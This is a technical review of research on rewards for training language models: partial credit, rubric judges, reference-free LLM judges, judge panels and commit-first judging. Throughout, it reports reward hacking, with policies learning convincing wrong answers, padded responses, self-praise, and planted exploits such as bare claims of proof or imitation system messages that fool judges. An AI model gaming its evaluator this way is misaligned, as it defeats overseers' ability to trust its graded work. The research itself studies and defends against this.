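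Partial credit was not essential to that gain. When the judge gave a single verdict on the whole response, the policy reached 80.8% with the smaller judge and 85.6% with the larger one. Using a checklist added 3.4 points with the smaller judge and made no real difference with the larger one. On responses from the starting policy, the smaller judge accepted only 48% of those that met every constraint when it gave an overall verdict, but it recognized 87% of met constraints when it considered them one at a time. Much of the checklist's benefit may therefore have come from asking the judge easier questions. Training with a binary reward that used the same per-item verdicts but required every item to pass would separate that benefit from the effect of partial credit.

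The checklist's quality mattered more than its format. After 200 steps with the smaller judge, the policy scored 75.1% with checklists written by the starting policy, 82.4% with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true list of constraints.

### When the policy marks its own checklist

When Dash and colleagues used one model as both policy and judge, the drift towards "yes" described earlier cut its IFEval score from 73.9% to 55.1%. When they instead used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge, the score was 73.8% after 200 steps. The model was evidently too weak a judge to improve the policy, but it did no damage while its grading stayed fixed.

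To stabilize the shared model, Dash and colleagues trained it as a judge on labeled examples and on recent responses on which its repeated verdicts mostly agreed. They also penalized "yes" verdicts on some items in responses that failed the checklist overall. With these safeguards and eight verdicts per item, the policy reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Too strong a penalty reduced the gain, probably because it also suppressed deserved "yes" verdicts.

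### Easy points in physics

Partial credit from a program can't drift this way, but it can still reward the wrong things. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) used 2,268 physics problems to train an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. The binary reward required a correct final answer. The graded reward added terms for answer format, consistent physical units, well-formed symbolic expressions and respect for conservation laws. The table gives accuracy on open-ended problems, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

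| Test | Before training | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| PhysUniBench (open-ended) | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

The binary reward beat the graded reward by 4.9 to 8.9 points on three of the four tests and roughly tied with it on the fourth. On two multiple-choice tests, the graded reward was ahead by at most 0.6 points.

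Yang argues that, after normalization, the extra terms matter only when they change the ranking within a group, which happens mostly among wrong answers. For example, if all 16 answers to a question about speed are wrong, the graded reward can favor a neatly presented answer in meters per second over an untidy one that is closer to the correct answer. The policy then learns to present its answers well, even if its physics doesn't improve.

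This explanation is plausible, but Yang did not remove the terms one at a time to see which caused the trouble. The comparison used one random seed and stopped at 60 steps. Across three seeds, the binary policy's PhysReason score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so the gap on PhysReason, the largest in the table, is also one of the least certain. The gaps on OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A are more convincing because those scores varied by less than two points. The training method also filtered out problems that the policy always or never solved, which removed many of the tied groups where a graded reward can help most.

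### Easy tests in programming

Unit tests seem better suited to partial credit, because passing some of them is evidence that a program partly works. But a problem may have dozens of tests that nearly every attempt passes and only a few that check the hard part. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this imbalance on a set of competitive programming problems, using an 8-billion-parameter policy. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the policy's attempts passed each one.

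Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one. A program that passes only the easy tests earns a pass rate of 0.9. A program that passes the hard test but fails two easy ones earns 0.8, so the update favors the first program even though it doesn't solve the hard part of the problem. A simple method that is too slow for large inputs can be a mediocre output of the kind in Shang and colleagues' theorem, because it is common, scores well and may share little with the fast solution.

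Wang and colleagues call this effect cardinality bias and attribute it to easy tests dominating the group's average reward because there are more of them. The distortion comes from tests that most but not all attempts pass. A test that every attempt passes adds the same amount to every reward, so its contribution cancels out.

Their method, VeRPO, gives each test the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)}$$

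where $\rho_j$ is the share of current attempts that pass test $j$, and $\hat N(\rho_j)$ is a smoothed count of the tests with similar pass rates. (The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator.) In the example, let the easy tests have pass rates of 0.9 and the hard one 0.1, and set $\alpha$ to 1. Each easy test then has a weight of about 0.045 and the hard one about 0.90. The program that passes only the easy tests earns 0.41 and the one that solves the hard case earns 1.22, which reverses their order. VeRPO also gives a separate binary reward for passing every test, so that complete success still counts for something beyond the sum of its parts.

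The researchers let the policy attempt each problem up to four times, with feedback from the tests after each attempt. The table shows the success rate on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary binary reward | 31.6% |
| Raw pass rate | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's binary part alone | 34.7% |
| Raw pass rate plus VeRPO's binary part | 35.8% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests alone | 37.6% |
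| Full VeRPO | 40.4% |

The raw pass rate produced far fewer tied groups than the binary reward but trained a slightly worse policy. Reducing ties is not enough if the new updates point in a poor direction. About three points of VeRPO's 8.8-point lead came from other changes, since its binary part alone also beat the ordinary binary reward. The weighted tests added the remaining 5.8 points, while the raw pass rate added only one point. Codeforces was also VeRPO's best result. Across six benchmarks, its average lead over the binary reward was 3.1 points in this setting and 1.3 points when the policy had only one attempt per problem.

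### Misapplied rubrics and incomplete rubrics

Outside mathematics and programming, partial credit often comes from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. Such a reward can go wrong because the judge credits criteria the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. A more accurate judge can fix only the first problem.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in one set of runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in the other. They checked the judges' verdicts against a panel of three leading commercial models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not used in training.

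To detect misapplied criteria, the researchers measured how much of the judge's newly given credit was wrong. Of the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, they calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so most of the apparent new progress was false by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way on medical questions.

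The false credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, such as giving a dose when the criterion required both a dose and a warning. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a task into criteria therefore doesn't eliminate undeserved partial credit, because a judge can still give too much credit on a single criterion.

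To look for omissions in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the trained and starting policies. On the medical run with the stronger judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without the rubric, they preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. Errors by the training judge can't explain this reversal, because the stronger panel rated the trained policy higher on the rubric.

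Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale. It rated the policy lower on every other measure, by 0.85 points for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

A possible reason is that criteria rewarding a response for including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true or penalize unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and penalty criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Even an author who can list the facts that a good medical answer should mention can't anticipate every false or irrelevant statement that a policy might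 add.

With the stronger judge, overall quality fell less than half as much as with the weak judge on medical questions, and about a fifth as much on scientific questions. But even in the best case, the scientific run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on only 37.6% of prompts when it judged without the rubric.

These results come from one training run per setting, and the panel's ratings are only a substitute for those of human experts. The panel also rated conciseness separately, which may have made it less tolerant of long answers when rating overall quality. The link between the rubrics' contents and the decline is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the weights or adding criteria that penalize errors.

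A controlled experiment shows more directly that misplaced credit can cause this damage. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a 27-billion-parameter judge. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response contained a chosen irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself, and recorded the ordinary rubric score separately. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. This hacking began between steps 68 and 478. It never appeared in the other two settings, perhaps because the policy rarely produced the feature by chance.

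On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the unmodified rubric reward. When the reward also included the easily earned bonus for self-praise, training lowered the score to 36.1.

### When partial credit is worth giving

Partial credit can help most when complete successes are too rare to appear in most groups and the steps that earn credit also lead towards a full solution. It is riskier when the policy already produces a particular incomplete answer far more often than a complete one, and when the steps towards that answer lead away from the solution. If groups usually contain both successes and failures, a binary reward already provides a usable signal, and partial credit must be accurate to improve on it.

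The amount of credit also matters. Suppose 1% of outputs for a prompt are complete, 30% are the same incomplete answer, and the rest are spread thinly over many worthless answers. Under Shang and colleagues' equation, the complete answer initially becomes less likely if the incomplete one earns more than about 0.16, and more likely if it earns less.

But lowering the credit has much less effect in GRPO. About 92% of groups of eight outputs for this prompt would contain no complete answer, and in those groups normalization makes scores of 0 and 0.1 equivalent to 0 and 0.5. For small credits to have small effects, the trainer also has to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. VeRPO leaves out this division, and its success rate on Codeforces fell from 40.4% to 38.1% when the researchers put it back.

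Partial credit can also be temporary. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy that almost never succeeded at first did better when trained with partial credit and then a binary reward than with a binary reward throughout. The switch should happen once groups regularly contain complete successes, so the trainer needs to record how often the policy fully succeeds separately from the reward.

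For a rubric, full marks may not mean full success, so the trainer also needs an outside check on quality. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the training reward was still at or near its peak at the end, long after the panel's scores had stopped improving. (Rubrics that grade the steps of an argument bring further problems, which a later section covers.)

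## Convincing wrong answers that judges accept

The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs had a rubric and still credited claims that the responses didn't contain. A reference-free judge is given just the question and a candidate answer, so unless it solves the problem itself, it can only assess whether the answer looks correct.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference answer. Adding the correct answer to the prompt reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with those of human annotators. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that ratings from 12 judge models clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses seem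 strong when a judge reads each one on its own.

Training can make the problem worse, because the policy may learn to produce whatever kinds of wrong answer the judge accepts.

### The gap between acceptance and accuracy

A simple formula shows how far a judge's acceptance rate can overstate a policy's accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct. As before, $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Accepted answers are either correct ones that the judge didn't reject or wrong ones that it let through:

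$$\text{acceptance} = a(1-\rho^-) + (1-a)\rho^+$$

Subtracting the accuracy $a$ from both sides gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\rho^+ - a\rho^-$$

Since $\rho^+$ can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-a$. It is at most 10 percentage points for a policy that is right 90% of the time and at most 80 for one that is right 20% of the time.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derived this formula and tested it on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In the main experiment, one 4-billion-parameter model both wrote the answers and judged them without a reference answer. The model answered each training question four times, and Zhou paired an answer it had accepted with one it had rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler alternative to GRPO, then made the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A program not used in training compared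 the final answers with the correct ones.

On 1,319 test problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three seeds. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The reported error rates closely reproduce these figures. Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of correct ones, so the formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. This matches the measured gap of 0.716 − 0.209 = 0.507. After training, the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of correct ones, which gives a gap of 0.716, slightly below the reported 0.735. The error rates come from the single seed with the mildest effect, while the reported gap is the average of all three seeds.

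More than two thirds of the final gap therefore existed before training began. Training widened it by about 23 points.

The same model wrote the answers and judged them, so training might have made it a more lenient judge, as happened to Dash and colleagues' shared model. Zhou checked this by giving the new answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. On a subset of 128 questions, this judge accepted 65% of the starting policy's wrong answers and 89% of the trained policy's. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 44% to 93%. The answers themselves had therefore become more convincing. Greater length doesn't explain this, because the wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before. In a control run that used the same algorithm but rewarded correctness, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap barely changed.

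### How much depends on low accuracy

Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by making it return a short structured answer with its usual reasoning switched off. It solved only a fifth of the problems, but the same model solved 93% of them when Zhou had it work them out as a judge. The gap shrank when Zhou let the policy reason.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
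|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, word problems, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, word problems, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, word problems, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

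In the third row, the gap is small mostly because the policy made few mistakes. The judge still accepted more than half of them. (The negative gap in the last row means that the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.)

Accuracy is also low without artificial restrictions when the problems are hard enough. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that reasoned freely about programming problems got 30% of them right, and its own acceptance rate was 27.5 points too high before training.

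The policy doesn't always learn to exploit the judge's weakness, either. When Zhou repeated the word-problem experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed flat in all five.

### Panels of judges

Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to several models that had taken no part in its training. If the policy had only learned the quirks of one judge, a judge from another family should have caught the errors. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model accepted.

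| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Unanimous panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These rates come from the mildest seed again. Averaged over three seeds, the unanimous panel accepted 65% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

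The blind spot that all the judges share, which Zhou gives as the reason for the panel's failure, explains only part of it. If the three judges had erred independently, all of them would have accepted a wrong answer 24% of the time before training and 47% after, which is the product of their separate rates. The panel's actual rates were 44% and 55%. The rate for independent judges is so high after training because each judge accepted most of the wrong answers.

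Using the panel as the training reward didn't help either. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The 14-billion-parameter judge, which wasn't on this panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

Zhou also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, and all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility. Then no voting rule can reject the most plausible wrong answers, provided that an extra "yes" never turns an acceptance into a rejection. The argument would not cover a panel with a member that recalculated every sum, because that member would not be responding to plausibility alone.

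Judges also often make the same mistakes when no policy has been trained to satisfy them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. By the standard formula for correlated votes, the nine are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different panel of ten is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

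### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used the usual GRPO setup rather than DPO on a model's own verdicts. Its judges were separate from the policy and frozen, so they couldn't adapt to the policy's new mistakes. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and first trained briefly on worked solutions. Each then generated solutions to GSM8K problems in groups of eight. The judge read the problem and the solution and had to decide, without reasoning first, whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a rescaled measure of the judge's preference for "yes" over "no", so solutions that an exact checker would score equally could get different rewards.

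Wang tried 12 pairings of these two policies with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using two to four seeds for each pairing. The table shows some of these pairings, along with control runs in which the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The accuracies are for 200 held-out problems under greedy decoding, in which the policy always chooses its most probable next token.

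| Source of reward | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
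| True labels | 0.5 billion | 33% → 32% | – |
| True labels | 1.5 billion | 61% → 65% | – |

No pairing's average accuracy rose by more than 3.7 points at any evaluation, about one standard error for a test of this size. A graded score broke the ties in these groups without detectably increasing the number of problems the policy solved, though a small gain is still possible.

To see whether the training recipe could have worked, Wang tested the control policies, which were trained on true labels, on 500 problems. True labels raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6) and the smaller policy's by 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9). The smaller policy's failure to improve with the judges may therefore be due more to the short training run than to the judges, although the short run can't explain why its accuracy fell to 2% and 9% with the weakest ones. For the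 larger policy, the judges' rewards do seem to be the problem. The comparison with the best judge is still rather weak evidence, because it rests on two control runs and a difference of about four points.

Accuracy on the training problems, however, rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from about 23% to 47%. During training, the policy samples its tokens at random, and these sampled answers start out less accurate than greedy ones. In the four rising pairings that Wang examined at step 50, the sampled answers had mostly become more like the greedy answers, which had barely improved. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, sampled accuracy rose by 13 points and greedy accuracy by only 0.4 points. Training on true labels produced the same early pattern.

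One accepted answer shows what the judges missed. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy had to find how many they drew altogether. It calculated Peter's pictures, then Quincy's, then the total:

$$5 + 3 = 8, \qquad 8 + 20 = 28, \qquad 5 + 8 + 28 = 31$$

The solution is correct until the last sum, which should be 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge still scored it 0.82, well within the range for acceptance.

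Most of the accepted errors were less subtle. An AI agent classified 220 answers that the judges had accepted and the scoring program had marked wrong. In 127 of them the plan was wrong, for instance because the policy skipped a step or multiplied instead of dividing. Another 54 contained an arithmetic error, and in 28 the policy misread a quantity in the question. Nine were correct or defensible. These answers were ordinary attempts at the problem, unlike the single braces that fooled Huang and colleagues' judge.

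### Judge quality and the capability gap

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Working at Google DeepMind with much larger models, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics. The frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

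The policy started slightly below that level and reached a peak of 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained with an exact checker. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. Training with a reference-free judge can therefore improve a policy's accuracy before reward hacking lowers it, although no such improvement occurred in Zhou's and Wang's experiments. But without correct answers to test against, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

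Hacking began sooner when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This could be because the weaker judge was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it was less capable relative to the policy, or both. Wang tried to separate these explanations by comparing judge-policy pairs in which the better judge had the smaller lead over its policy.

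Wang measured judge quality by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The capability gap was the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, after converting both to log-odds:

$$\text{capability gap} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

By this measure, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was further ahead of the small policy (2.40) than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger policy (1.49). But the small policy learned to fool its judge faster, which suggests that the gap doesn't determine how fast this happens. The 3-billion-parameter judge's false positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps, while the better judge's took about 90. Late in training, the two rates had covered 82% and 41% of that distance. Two more judge-policy pairings gave the same ordering.

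Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC ended up less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation for the capability gap was −0.30, and its interval included zero.

This doesn't establish that judge quality matters more than the gap. The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. With only two policies, Wang's gap is the judge's AUC in log-odds minus one of two constants, so the two explanations make similar predictions for most pairings. The pairings also share judges and policies, so they contain less information than 12 independent experiments would. Neither measure's correlation with how soon the hacking started was clearly different from zero.

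Wang also did not test a judge much weaker than the policy it grades, which is the case that worried Kenton and colleagues. The only judge smaller than its policy solved nearly as many problems (58.5%, compared with the policy's 61%).

A higher AUC did not guarantee safety either. Wang's best judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted 16–22% of wrong answers at the start of training and about half of them late in training. Wang's judges were all general-purpose models used without further training, so the link between AUC and robustness may not hold for judges trained for the job. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge became more accurate on static tests but then easier to exploit.

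### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 91% of wrong answers to problems that it could nearly always solve. It evidently didn't use that ability when judging someone else's answer.

Prompting the judge to solve the problem independently and reject the answer if uncertain made only a modest difference, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the candidate answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the candidate answer was in the prompt throughout. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, calls this procedure commit-first judging.

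The 1.2% represents roughly one acceptance, since the test had 128 questions and the policy would have answered about 90 of them wrongly. Zhou's larger test, on all 1,319 problems, supports the figure. The judge saw each candidate answer only after finishing its own solution, and it accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

The judge's own error rate sets an upper limit on its false positives. Suppose it solves a share $s$ of the problems on which the candidate is wrong. It accepts a wrong candidate only when its own answer is identical, and in that case its own answer must be wrong too. Therefore

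$$\rho^+ \le 1 - s$$

With $s$ at 0.93, the limit is 7%. The actual rate was lower because the judge and the policy rarely made the same mistake. The limit applies only if the candidate doesn't influence the judge's answer, so a rate above it can reveal such influence. The judge that Zhou told to solve the problem first had a false positive rate of 71.9%, about ten times the limit, so it either copied from the candidate or never properly solved the problem.

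Extra reasoning may account for some of the improvement. Zhou's ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while in the repeat with Gemma, the model that solved the problems independently could reason for up to 2,048. Giving an ordinary judge the same 2,048-token limit would show how much of the benefit comes from committing to an answer.

The policy also didn't learn to exploit the method when it was used as a training reward. Across three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But accuracy stayed essentially flat, and a commit-first judge loses the main advantage of a graded score. It in effect checks each answer against its own and gives zero to every wrong answer that differs, so a group with no correct answers will usually be as uninformative as it is with an exact checker.

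### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Under commit-first judging, the average reward for an answer is the probability that the judge would give that answer itself. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the judge's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the pictures add up to 41, and a judge gets 41 one time in three and 31 the rest of the time. A policy that answers 31 earns 0.67 on average, and one that answers 41 earns 0.33.

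If the policy's wrong answers are all 31, then $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are both 0.67 and $J$ is −0.33, so training makes the policy worse. A judge that is wrong just as often but gives a different wrong answer each time does far less damage, because its answers rarely match the policy's wrong ones.

*No Free Labels* (2025) reports early evidence of this limit from questions that include business and finance problems. Giving a judge its own answer as a reference brought its verdicts closer to those of human annotators only on questions it could already answer. Zhou found the same when using a judge to pick the best of 16 candidate programs. Writing a solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap between acceptance and accuracy from 37.8 to 22.7 points, but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

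Gozel, who is founding a company to assess automated judges, ran a small experiment that shows both outcomes. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs over 12 rounds, and each round built on the two highest-scoring programs so far. Half the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel then counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests.

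| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Commit-first judge, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the winning program wrongly merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which don't touch. The ordinary judge correctly described what the line responsible did, but praised it. On the second task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed durations and passed only two thirds of the hidden checks. In one of the commit-first runs, the candidate programs ended up with exactly that score.

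Gozel suggests having the judge attempt the tasks beforehand to find out where the method is safe. The results support this only in part. Opus failed the duration task in all three trial attempts, which fits the suggestion, but it also failed two of three on the interval task, where commit-first judging worked perfectly. The judge commits to one solution at the start of each run, so on a task it solves only sometimes, the outcome depends on which solution it writes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task every time. When it served as the ordinary judge on that task, only 4 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 while failing the hidden tests.

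### When many answers are acceptable

The limit of $1-s$ applies only to false positives. If a question has 20 equally good answers and the judge commits to one at random, requiring an exact match rejects a good candidate 95% of the time. Accepting any answer that seems equally good would avoid this, but the judge would then be assessing plausibility again.

Giving a judge a single reference can make it reject more correct statements. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a judge look for errors in news summaries. Given the original article, it wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. Adding a good summary by a human writer raised this to 70%, apparently because the judge treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. On factual questions with one correct answer, however, a reference raised the judge's average accuracy on right and wrong answers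 to 91.9%, from 64.5% with no supporting material. Both results come from a single judge model and one dataset each.

*CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports a similar problem with riddles, where judges rejected 25–29% of valid alternative answers but only about 5% of answers that human annotators had labeled simply correct. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), 5 of 624 answers judged against references were wrongly accepted and 66 were wrongly rejected, mostly where the reference list was incomplete. A committed answer would probably cause at least as many wrong rejections, since it gives the judge only one version and may itself be wrong.

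Kenton and colleagues tested debate, which doesn't require the judge to have its own answer. A second copy of the policy criticizes each solution and gets a higher reward when the judge rejects it. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The critic had to keep to a word limit because, in early trials without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length, whether or not the solution was wrong.

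## Which of a judge's errors the trained model picks up

A judge's mistake affects training only if the policy produces outputs that trigger it. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. That would explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited their fine-tuned judge but not the original one, even though the original also accepted many worthless strings on static tests.

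### Frequency times acceptance

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a number that a developer can calculate before training. They call it exposure, and it estimates how many rewards a worthless pattern of output will collect in each of the first training steps:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs per step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that follow the pattern, and $f$ is the share of those outputs that the judge accepts. With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of outputs and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A pattern that the judge always accepts but that appears once in 10,000 outputs has an exposure of 0.026, or one reward every 39 steps.

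The researchers tested 14 kinds of output that contain no real attempt at the problem, including isolated symbols, random characters, bare claims that the answer is correct, text imitating a system message, and the opening words of a solution with nothing after them. Seven judges of 0.5 to 35 billion parameters compared the policy's answers with reference answers. The researchers measured the accuracy of six of these judges on ordinary answers, and it was high, averaging 93–99% across right and wrong ones.

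The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers to mathematics problems, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all of them. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by briefly fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the answers with each pattern. Each pattern's share rotated across three seeds, so its frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

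They then trained the policy with GRPO in 36 runs of 300 steps each, 33 of them with planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once its accepted outputs had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations, which happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2.

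A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict whether the policy would exploit it. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), yet on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted one isolated symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Because the policy needs only one string that works, an average over many strings of the same kind can hide differences that matter.

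Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than ordinary data would contain. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3–3.8% of the data. In each pair, the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows two of these runs, both with the same 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

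| Run | Pattern | Share of outputs | Accepted | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | yes, from step 60 |
| 1 | Unsupported claim of proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
| 2 | Unsupported claim of proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes, from step 60 |
| 2 | Imitation system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

In all six runs, the trained model picked up the pattern with the higher exposure. It picked up the unsupported claim of proof in the second run, where that claim was more common, but not in the first, where it was rare.

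Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, a pattern received between 234 and 804 rewards before the model began exploiting it, so doubling the pattern's exposure roughly halved the delay. The fitted curve puts the start at about step 140 for an exposure of 2 and about step 70 for an exposure of 4. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation began somewhat earlier than the curve predicted.

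When the researchers repeated two runs with the winning pattern automatically rejected, the policy exploited a different pattern only 10 and 20 steps later. Another pattern can also replace the winner without any blocking. Once the winner fills most of a group, the group's average reward is close to the winner's acceptance rate, so a pattern that the judge accepts more often will score above average. The initial loser later replaced the winner in three of the four two-pattern runs where the loser had the higher acceptance rate.

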